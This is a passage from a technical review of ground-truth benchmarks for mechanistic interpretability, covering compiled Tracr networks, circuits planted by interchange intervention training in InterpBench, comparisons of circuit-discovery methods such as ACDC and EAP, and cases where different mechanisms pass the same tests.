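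A sparse autoencoder could also score poorly without being wrong. In the first example, the dimension for the token "x" and the variable `is_x` are both 1 on every "x" and 0 everywhere else, from the first MLP layer onwards. The answer key lists them as two features. An autoencoder penalized for total activation would tend to report a single feature, because the penalty would be 2 for representing them separately but only √2, about 1.4, for one feature that combines both directions. Activations from that layer could not distinguish the two, so the autoencoder's score depends on whether the key lists variables or distinguishable features.

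Other failures can't be explained by differences between compiled and trained networks. A circuit-finding method would be wrong if it included the first attention layer in the circuit that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, because that layer adds nothing. It would also be wrong if it left out the second attention layer, which the network needs to produce the answer. Even in these cases, the researcher has to say which type of ablation defines the circuit, as Miller and colleagues' compiled example showed.

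A failure on a compiled network therefore disqualifies a method if the method is claimed to work on any transformer, or if the network meets all the conditions the method relies on. Otherwise, the failure shows where the method stops working, and users have to find out whether it works on their own network.

### Many programs, and the way back from weights

One or two compiled networks can't show how reliable a method is, and RASP programs are hard to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore collected 121 programs and their compiled weights in a dataset called TracrBench. Most use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, but one uses 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. They had hoped to leave the programming to language models. In 2024, however, GPT-4 Turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly, even with five attempts at each, although it could solve 96% of the same tasks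 in Python. People had to write the rest. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the dataset for testing methods but not for developing them, because it is small and its weights are so unlike learned ones. (INTERPBENCH tackles the second problem by training networks to contain known circuits.)

A compiler produces matching pairs of programs and weights, which can also be used to train a model to recover programs from weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to write each program given its weights. On 1,000 new networks, the transformer reproduced 26% of the programs exactly. In 73% of cases, its program gave the same outputs as the original.

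The 73% is the share of networks whose behaviour the decompiler recovered. The share for which it recovered the mechanism lies somewhere between the two figures. Some of the programs that count only towards the 73% differ trivially from the originals. One took the absolute value of a variable where the original replaced negative values with zero, and the variable was never negative. But a program can also produce the same outputs by a different method. In a sample of 10,000 programs from the training data, about 60% matched at least one other program on all 1,000 test inputs, while only about 5% were literal duplicates.

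The decompiler is far from practical. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that it has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, and that compiled weights are sparse and regular, unlike the dense, messy weights that training produces. Even a correct program of 5 to 12 lines can take a person several minutes to understand.

Huang and colleagues avoided the problem of unrealistic weights by decompiling ordinarily trained transformers, and the sorting program they found is very different from Tracr's. Their network reads a list such as 10, 15, 4, 9 and then writes out the sorted version one number at a time. They found that at each step, a head attends to the numbers larger than the last one written, most strongly to the smallest of them. An MLP layer then picks out the strongest candidate, and if no number is larger, the network stops. The program doesn't count smaller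 numbers or compute a target position, as Tracr's does. Part of the difference comes from the task, since Tracr's network has to fill every position at once. But together with the one-layer networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, this makes three ways for a transformer to sort, and Tracr's compiled program covers only one of them.

By late 2026, language models could write a network's weights and turn weights back into a program without special training. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network, not a transformer, that plays a version of the video game Breakout. Astra had to reply once, without running any code. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the network the researchers examined were not zero. They then gave the weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5,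 which could analyse the numbers but not run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both found that the network predicts where the ball will land, moves the paddle there and ignores the bricks.

The models did much worse with learned weights. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games of their own design and asked Astra what each had learned to do. It recovered where things are on the board, which a simple picture of the first layer's weights also shows, but mostly missed how the games work. The two tests differ somewhat, since one involves identifying an unfamiliar game and the other involves translating a network when the rules are known. Still, the perfect score on written weights would have been a very poor guide to how well the models read learned ones.

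Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same design. This task is hard to compile because, unlike Breakout, it has no simple strategy that a programmer can write down. If compiled networks cover only tasks with such a strategy, they can't test whether an interpretability method works on the tasks where people most need it. Goworek and colleagues suggest that language models could still supply more varied test cases than people have written so far, but say that someone would have to establish whether these are relevant to trained networks.

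### Newer compilers

Later compilers remove some of Tracr's restrictions. *ALTA* (2024) introduced a language with loops, which a transformer can run by applying the same layer repeatedly. Programs in this language can add numbers of any length or check whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. Like RASP, though, *ALTA* can't express circuits that adjust the probabilities of different outputs.

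Other projects compile a general-purpose computer into the transformer. In *Loom* (2026), the weights are the same whatever program the transformer runs, and the program is in the input data. This makes it a strange test case for interpretability. A tool that looked for a sorting circuit in the weights would correctly find none, even while the transformer was sorting, just as Jonas and Kording could not have found Donkey Kong in the microprocessor's transistors.

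Tracr also assumes an older transformer design. Its networks have no normalisation, a step in which current models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so in these models a compiled variable with the value 3 might reach the next layer as 0.3 on one input and 30 on another. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) addresses this by storing a fixed reference value next to each variable. Normalisation multiplies both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and Sah designed weights that compute the ratio.

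With this and other techniques, Sah inserted circuits for six-digit arithmetic into two ordinary pretrained language models without further training. The models then got 99.17% and 100% of test problems right. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends a similar compiler to insert the calculations of a whole trained network.

Sah's work places known circuits inside a real language model, which Tracr could not do, but these circuits are easy to tell apart from everything around them. They occupy more than a thousand extra dimensions, which he added to the stream so that they would not interfere with what the model had already learned. A method that found them would show that it can pick out a tidy mechanism next to an untidy one. This is easier than finding a learned circuit that shares its dimensions with thousands of others.

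The remaining approach combines compilation with training. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to reproduce the internal representations of a Tracr network layer by layer. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) introduced Cajal, a programming language that lets researchers compile part of a network and train the rest by gradient descent. A later paper by Cajal's creators, *Compiling to transformers*, compiled a program that conditionally reverses sequences into one attention head, and the surrounding transformer learned to use it.

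Cajal's developers call the result a partial ground truth because the program specifies only one part of the network and the other weights are learned. The compressed sorting network is a reason to check even the specified part after training. The learned weights around it may store its inputs in an unexpected format, even if the compiled weights stay frozen.

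## Circuits planted by training

Training can undo a hand-built mechanism, as it did when the compressed sorting network changed how it stored target positions, but it can also enforce one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* uses interchange intervention training (IIT), which rewards a network for responding to interventions as a chosen program would. Gradient descent finds the weights, so they can be as messy as any learned weights, but researchers decide in advance which components should do what. The chosen program is a good answer key only to the extent that training rules out other mechanisms, and the first version of IIT did not rule out enough of them.

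### Rewarding the right response to an intervention

The chosen program is called the causal model. It has named variables and rules for computing each one from the others. The researchers decide which components of the network should carry each variable, and each training step then goes like this:

1. Draw two inputs, a base b and a source s.
2. Run the causal model on b, but give one variable, V, the value it would have on s.
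3. Run the network on b, but give the components that should carry V, written Π(V), the activations they would have on s.
4. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's.

Steps 2 and 3 are interchange interventions. The loss adds up the disagreements over pairs of inputs:

L_IIT = Σ over b, s of Loss( IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here C is the causal model, N is the network, IntInv is the output after the intervention, and Loss is any standard measure of the difference between two outputs.

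In the paper's smallest example, a network with two inner units must output "true" only if both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the first unit computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second. The second unit computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the units add up to more than 1. This is correct for all four input combinations, since two true inputs give 1.05 and the others give at most 0.55.

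According to the causal model, each unit should carry one input. Suppose the base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, false), and the first unit's activation is replaced with its value from the source. Both variables in the causal model are then true, so the answer should be "true". But the network's units contain 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree, is 81.25%. After a single IIT update, all 32 swaps gave the right answer.

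No ordinary input gives the two units the values 0.45 and 0.5 together, so more ordinary training data would never have exposed the mismatch. If the IIT loss reaches zero, the network and the causal model agree on every swap the loss covers. The loss rarely reaches zero in larger networks, and researchers report the accuracy instead.

### Components outside the circuit can still matter

IIT only swaps the activations of components that are supposed to carry a variable. Gupta and colleagues point out that the remaining components can still help produce the output. In their example, a network with three components should compute 3x + 2, and only component A belongs to the circuit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A outputs 2x + 2. Component B halves A's output and subtracts 1, which gives x. Component C outputs 0, and the network adds all three outputs to get 3x + 2.

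For x = 4, A gives 10 and B gives 4, so the output is 14, which is correct. If A gets its activation for x = 1, it gives 4, B then gives 1, and the output is 5, which matches the causal model's output for x = 1. IIT therefore applies no penalty, although B supplies part of the answer. The problem appears only if someone swaps B. With its activation for x = 1, B gives 1 while A still gives 10, so the output is 11 instead of 14.

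Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds this kind of swap to the training:

L_strict = Σ over b, s of Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

U is a component outside the circuit, and y_b is the correct output for the base. A third loss rewards correct answers on ordinary runs. B now has to give the same output for every x, so A has to do all the computation that depends on x.

One remaining loophole is that B can contribute a constant. If A gives 3x and B always gives 2, no swap of B changes anything, but the network needs B's 2 to get the right answer.

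Second, the original SIIT swaps only one outside component at a time. Suppose A and B work as they did at first, and C checks their outputs and adds whatever B has left out. In an ordinary run, C adds 0. If B alone gets its activation for x = 1, C adds the missing 3 and the output stays at 14. If C alone gets its activation for x = 1, it still adds 0. B's effect on the output shows only when both are swapped. Gupta and colleagues call this backup behaviour and later changed the training to discourage it. Each outside component now has a 50% chance of being swapped, so many change at once.

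### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to make InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with planted circuits, which they published in 2024 and revised in 2025. For 85 of them, the causal model is a program that Tracr compiled, such as one that flags spam keywords or one that removes repeated tokens. The last transformer has a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task. The InterpBench transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the ones Tracr compiled usually have one or two, so some heads are outside the circuit.

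The main tests use 16 of these networks, which Gupta and colleagues trained until they passed every swap on a validation set, both inside and outside the circuit. They measured a component's effect by swapping its activation and counting how often the output changed. In 12 of the 16 networks, this rate rounded to zero for every component outside the circuit, and the highest rate for an outside component in any network was 9%. When they trained the same circuits with IIT alone, several outside components had large effects. IIT made the chosen components behave correctly but did not confine the computation to them, while SIIT did both, at least for one swap at a time.

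The learned weights are also much more like ordinary ones than Tracr's. For the task of finding the fraction of "x" tokens, Gupta and colleagues compared how the weights were distributed, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. Tracr's weights were 6.87 away from those of an ordinarily trained network, and the SIIT network's were 0.16 away. They also let a search method choose circuits of different sizes, removed everything else and recorded the accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for SIIT networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr's and 0.86 for IIT without the strict loss. The difference between IIT and SIIT is too small to rely on, but it would make sense if confinement made networks somewhat less realistic, since nothing in ordinary training keeps a computation within chosen components.

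Some programs are hard to plant. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the same procedure to 30 more programs, and only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check that the circuit had been reproduced. A benchmark made this way contains the mechanisms that gradient descent can train into a small transformer using the components people assigned to them. A search method's average score on these circuits may not hold for circuits that training would have arranged differently.

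### Searching for a circuit

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 networks to compare automated methods for finding circuits. Each method needs pairs of inputs, one normal and one contrasting, and looks for connections that carry the difference between them.

ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery) starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from the contrasting input, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. The remaining connections form the circuit. ACDC is slow because it runs the network separately for every connection.

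Subnetwork probing instead gives each component a coefficient that mixes its normal activation with the contrasting one. Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together to preserve the output, with a penalty for each component kept. An edgewise version has a coefficient for every connection. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, adapted subnetwork probing from an earlier technique that set components to zero and trained a separate classifier on what was left.

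Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every swap without performing any of them. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is

(a_u − a′_u) · ∂m/∂a_v,

where a_u and a′_u are u's activations on the normal and contrasting inputs, and the second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the measured behaviour m changes with v's input. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for all connections.

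EAP works badly where the slope changes, as it does in Tracr's sorting network. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. The signal is 3 on the normal input and 0 on the contrasting one, so a real swap would lower m by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP's estimate is zero. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope at several points between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first has a slope of 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6. With ten points, it is 0.9.

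### What the comparison found

Each method can return a larger or smaller circuit, so Gupta and colleagues compared them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. The table compares ACDC with each of the other methods over the 16 networks. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a random network is higher than the other method's score on a random network, with ties counting as half.

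| Rival of ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The result in the first row was new. Earlier tests, which mostly treated circuits that people had found by hand as correct, had shown ACDC and subnetwork probing doing about equally well. But those tests covered only a few tasks, and their reference circuits were doubtful. Gupta and colleagues checked the best-known one, the GPT-2 circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Swapping a component in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside ones. These averages exclude the first MLP layer, which is not in the reference circuit even though swapping it changed the output 99.9% of the time. A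 method that correctly included that layer would have received a lower score.

Part of ACDC's advantage may come from the scoring. Ordinary subnetwork probing selects components, not connections, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected whenever both of its ends were. A method scored this way can't leave out an unused connection between two components in the circuit, even if it has identified the components perfectly. The edgewise version avoids this problem, and against it ACDC's effect size falls to 0.54, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figures therefore show a substantial advantage only over the ordinary version, although the researchers conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both.

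They also take the lack of a significant difference to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC. A comparison over 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference, so it is safer to say that the benchmark didn't detect one. EAP-IG is still more practical for large models because it doesn't need a separate run for each connection.

### Small gradients

EAP's poor result may be due more to the networks than to EAP. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the SIIT networks. They suggest that this came from training the networks until they passed every swap, and that the small gradients could have held back both EAP and subnetwork probing, which rely on gradients. ACDC performs real swaps, so it would not be affected.

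Small gradients alone can't explain EAP's failure, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, EAP would return the same circuits. The shrinkage has to be uneven, as in the example of the signal at 3, where the slope vanished although the signal mattered. EAP-IG also measures the slope at other points, so its success fits this explanation. Small gradients could affect subnetwork probing more directly, because they weaken the pull towards keeping a component while the penalty for keeping it stays the same. However, the researchers tried a range of penalties.

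Researchers could vary only the size of the gradients, as the robot lobster's builders varied the spacing of its sensors. They could plant each circuit several times, stopping training at a different point each time, and check whether EAP's score falls as the gradients shrink.

### Is the planted circuit the whole circuit?

Gupta and colleagues also tested their planted circuits with types of ablation that they had not used in training. When they replaced one component at a time with its average activation, components outside the circuits again had almost no effect. When they set components to zero, outside components had some effect in 8 of the 16 networks. The effect was largest in a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets in the input so far. Zeroing the median outside component changed that network's output 75% of the time, and zeroing one of them changed it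 every time. In the spam detector, zeroing an outside component changed up to 10% of outputs, but zeroing any single component in the circuit changed none.

A constant contribution would produce this pattern. In the 3x + 2 network, if B always gives 2, replacing B with its average has no effect, but setting it to zero makes every answer wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside components with large effects varied very little. They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable, because it can put a network in a state it never reaches by itself. Both points reduce the worry but don't remove it, because the planted circuit includes only the part of the network that responds to differences between inputs, not everything the network needs in order to work. A method that looks for everything the network needs would be scored as wrong for including the other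 components.

Replacing all the components outside the circuit with their averages at once gave a result that is harder to explain away. This is close to the usual test of faithfulness, and a complete circuit should pass it. Two of the 16 networks kept perfect accuracy. The median accuracy was about 86%, and the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens fell to 0%. The 0% is partly due to a strict definition of error, which counted any answer more than 0.05 off as wrong. With a tolerance of 0.25, the network got 84% right, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction.

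Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating so many components at once pushes the activations outside their normal range. But replacing a component with its average changes nothing if its output is always the same, no matter how many others are replaced. The components outside the circuit must therefore have varied between inputs or between positions in the text, and their combined variation must have mattered even though no single component's did. Backup behaviour would have this effect, and so would many small contributions that add up. The revised training targets this problem, but Gupta and colleagues used it only for the 69 networks they added later, and their comparison of search methods used the original 16.

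The answer key can also include components that have no effect on the output. In the network that copies its input, one component of the planted circuit never changed the output when the researchers swapped it. The key includes this component because the compiled program has a corresponding part, so a method that correctly left it out as having no effect would be penalised.

The benchmark is still useful, because its answer key is much better than the hand-found one for GPT-2 and the errors probably affect a minority of connections. Those errors could explain small differences between methods, but probably not one as large as the difference between ACDC and EAP.

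### Would a method that fails here fail on large models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that if a method can't find the right circuit in a tiny network with one task, it won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. As with compiled networks, this conclusion follows only if large models share the property that made the method fail, such as flat gradients.

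MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, can be used to test the claim. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a given variable. The first track includes four ordinary language models and one network with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which the researchers planted using a version of SIIT. They used AUROC to score how well methods recovered this circuit. The ordinary models have no known circuit to compare against, so for those they measured how far a circuit's faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits containing 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections. The best score on this measure is 0. The table gives selected results, all for the Mary-and-John task.

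| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Real swaps, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
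| Similarity of signals, no swaps | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Performing real swaps was the best method on GPT-2, but it scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, worse than random choice. Taken at face value, this is a counterexample to the worst-case claim. It is also odd, because EAP only approximates these swaps and yet scored 0.73. Mueller and colleagues mention that they used fewer examples for the real swaps, which are slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together. However, too few examples would add noise, which pushes a score towards 0.5 rather than below it.

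In the same table, by contrast, a method that links two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other did as well as one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit, but was among the worst on both ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and ablation on all three networks. If we rank the ten on each network, the correlation between the planted circuit's ranking and GPT-2's is about zero (−0.03), or 0.35 without the real swaps. The planted circuit's ranking has a correlation of 0.65 with Qwen's, while the two ordinary models' rankings have a correlation of only 0.47 with each other. On these figures, the planted network is no worse a guide to Qwen than GPT-2 is.

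Ten combinations and one planted network are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two kinds of score measure different things. A method can score well on GPT-2 by finding a circuit that gives the right output under ablation, even if the model doesn't use that circuit. The real swaps may therefore have found the wrong circuit in both networks, with only the planted one revealing the error. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of ablation can also reverse the ranking of methods, and EAP is an example. When Mueller and colleagues ran it with average activations instead of contrasting ones, its score on the planted circuit rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.78, but on GPT-2 its distance from 1 grew from 0.03 to 0.29. They scored the ordinary models with contrasting activations, which favours methods that use the same kind.

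The worst-case claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. A failure on a planted circuit is a good reason to distrust a method until somebody traces the failure to a property that the target lacks. EAP shows why this tracing is useful, since it was the weakest method on InterpBench's 16 networks but did about as well as EAP-IG on MIB's planted network. The use of planted circuits alone therefore can't explain its weak results on InterpBench.

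One task in MIB's other track was to find the variable that represents whether to carry a 1 when a model adds two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2, every method did about as well as chance. The methods may have missed the variable, or the model may add numbers without one. The experiment can't distinguish these because the model's true mechanism is unknown. In a network with a planted carry variable, the same result would mean the methods had missed it. On tasks where the methods did find something, the best method learned directions in the activations with help from the causal model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

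Competition has since improved the scores on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well for finding circuits. Entrants competed on faithfulness, so the improvement doesn't show that the new methods come closer to the circuits the models actually use.

### Passing by recognising planted circuits

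A good score on planted circuits can also be misleading. The strict loss discourages components outside the circuit from varying in ways that affect the output, so they tend to stay nearly constant. A crude tool could therefore score well by listing every component that varies between inputs, as it could on a compiled network.

This matters for methods that only observe activations. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) recorded activations and used regression to predict later components from earlier ones, without any swaps. On InterpBench's 16 networks and the Mary-and-John task, their method recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG, and much faster. It would be a real achievement if the method stayed as fast and accurate on large models. But correlations are an unusually good guide to causes in a network whose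 training has quietened irrelevant components, so the method's accuracy needs to be tested separately in networks where those components are active.

Tan and colleagues went further and trained a neural network on planted circuits. It takes a transformer's components, connections, activations and gradients as input and predicts which connections belong to the circuit. After training on 25 planted circuits, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 others. A version that could not pass information between neighbouring connections still reached 0.926, so most of the success came from the features of each connection by itself, which could include traces left by SIIT. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to planted circuits. Testing the network on circuits planted by a different method would show whether it has learned to recognise circuits in general or only the traces of SIIT.

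### Explaining what the components do

Finding a circuit does not show what each component computes. In a planted circuit, this is also known, because each component corresponds to a variable in the program. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used this correspondence to build AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 labelled components. They left out the Mary-and-John task because a language model might have memorized the published analysis.

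A language model agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, proposes what the component does, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then gives each component one of five labels, describes its role in words, and says what task the whole circuit performs. Two language models score the descriptions, and the lower score is used.

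| Model running the agent | Correct labels | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

An agent could probably get most of the labels right without running any experiments. Of the 163 components, 120 are MLP layers and 43 are attention heads. The two labels for moving information between positions, "aggregator" and "router", cover exactly 43 components, and the other three cover 120. If those 43 are the attention heads, as the counts suggest, an agent that called every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a "mapper", the most common label, would get 104 of 163 right, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is hardly better. The descriptions are a harder test, and no model scored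 above 0.59.

An agent can also name the task without understanding the circuit. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, with the same model and information as their own agent but no prescribed procedure. It identified as many tasks as their agent did, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. Matching behaviour without knowing the mechanism is an old difficulty, but here the agent's record shows whether it investigated the mechanism.

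The stronger models usually proposed explanations that fit their observations, but they failed more often at testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code crashed, so many of its proposals remained unresolved.

Khan and colleagues then tested the agents on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers that other researchers had found. They worked out reference answers with their own interventions, and three people marked the agents' descriptions. Claude got 8 of the 10 right and 2 partly right, and GPT-5.4 got 6 right and 3 partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of planted circuits, got 1 right and 7 wrong.

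One circuit is weak evidence, but the type of mistake suggests a reason for the reversal. Some components of the Llama circuit contain information about the answer without affecting it much, because other components do the same job. Gemini tended to treat that information as evidence that the component was responsible for the answer. This habit would rarely have caused mistakes on the planted circuits, because SIIT trains the assigned components to do the computation and discourages other components from duplicating it. To test for the habit, a benchmark's makers would have to deliberately plant components that carry the answer but do nothing with it.

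## Different mechanisms that pass the same tests

Better interventions could have corrected Gemini's mistakes about the Llama circuit. They help less when two contradictory accounts of a network pass the same tests. A researcher can then build one of the mechanisms, find that it works, and still not know whether the trained network uses the other.

### Two accounts of one small network

Suppose a function takes three inputs, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. One way to compute it is to set m to 1 if x and y differ, then output 1 if m and z differ. Another is to set n to 1 if y and z differ, then output 1 if n and x differ.

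| x, y, z | m | Output from m and z | n | Output from n and x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs always agree, although m and n differ on four of the eight inputs.

Suppose someone builds a network that compares x with y first. Components A, B and C hold x, y and z. Component D computes m from A and B, and the output is 1 if D differs from C. A researcher who hasn't seen the design suspects that the network compares y with z first. She decides that B and C together carry n, and reads equal values as 0 and different values as 1.

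She tests this with interchange interventions. On the input 1, 0, 0 she gives B and C the values they would have on 0, 0, 1. Under her account, n is now 1, the same as x, so the output should be 0. In the network, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1, so D is 1, the same as C, and the output is 0. Her account also predicts the correct output for the other 63 pairs of inputs, so it scores 100%. The correct account, in which D carries m, also scores 100%.

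The network never compares y with z. She made that comparison herself when she chose how to read B and C. If she had required a single component to carry n, her account would have failed, because none does. But that requirement would be too strict for trained networks, which often spread a variable over many components.

### The clock and the pizza

Similar doubts arise about networks whose mechanisms nobody designed. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. One network had ordinary attention and seemed to use the "clock", the rotation mechanism that Nanda and colleagues had described. Another, whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally, was just as accurate, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that it used a different mechanism, the "pizza".

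On a clock face, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4 o'clock. The clock mechanism adds the angles of the two numbers to get the angle of 4. The pizza mechanism finds the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. This point lies toward 2 o'clock for 1 and 3, and toward 8 o'clock for 6 and 10. Doubling either direction gives 4, so every pair that makes 4 has its midpoint on the line from 2 to 8. A network can do the doubling approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The pizza mechanism therefore avoids the multiplication of inputs that the clock mechanism needs.

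The pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. 5 and 11 also make 4, but their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network uses several circles so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one is closer together on another. On a single circle, the two mechanisms give a possible answer c these scores:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

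pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the pizza network's score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are, and it did. After the researchers reduced the embeddings to one circle, the pizza network, which has fixed attention, got every sum wrong when the numbers were certain distances apart, but the distance did not affect the other network's accuracy. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits. The clock formula explained about 75%, which might have satisfied a researcher who had tried only that formula.

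Zhong and colleagues also mixed fixed and learned attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. This comparison covers only networks that arrange the numbers in circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those mechanisms for later work.

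Even the distinction between clock and pizza is now in dispute. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, the pairs of numbers filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. If attention had already added the angles, as the clock account says, each pair would have been on the rim of a circle. They also proved that the clock can't occur at this point under two main conditions: each neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and the offsets of the two waves follow the same distribution. They report that their trained networks met these conditions almost without exception.

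This is good evidence against the claim that attention completes the rotation. It doesn't account for the differences Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs, since two networks can process the same representation differently. More than two years after the original paper, researchers with access to every weight still disagreed about whether two tiny networks use the same mechanism.

### Counting the explanations

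Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

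They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run without the rest of the network. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in every way that fitted the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 altogether. They also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. They found 159 assignments of steps to neurons that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each formula.

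The figure of 45,500 overstates the problem. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs on its own, regardless of what the excluded neurons do when the whole network runs, and two circuits counted separately even if they differed by only one connection. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they passed interventions on the network itself. There are probably more than 159, since the researchers considered only interpretations that give each gate a single neuron.

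As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. The researchers searched only the sparser circuits in the larger networks, so the true numbers are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

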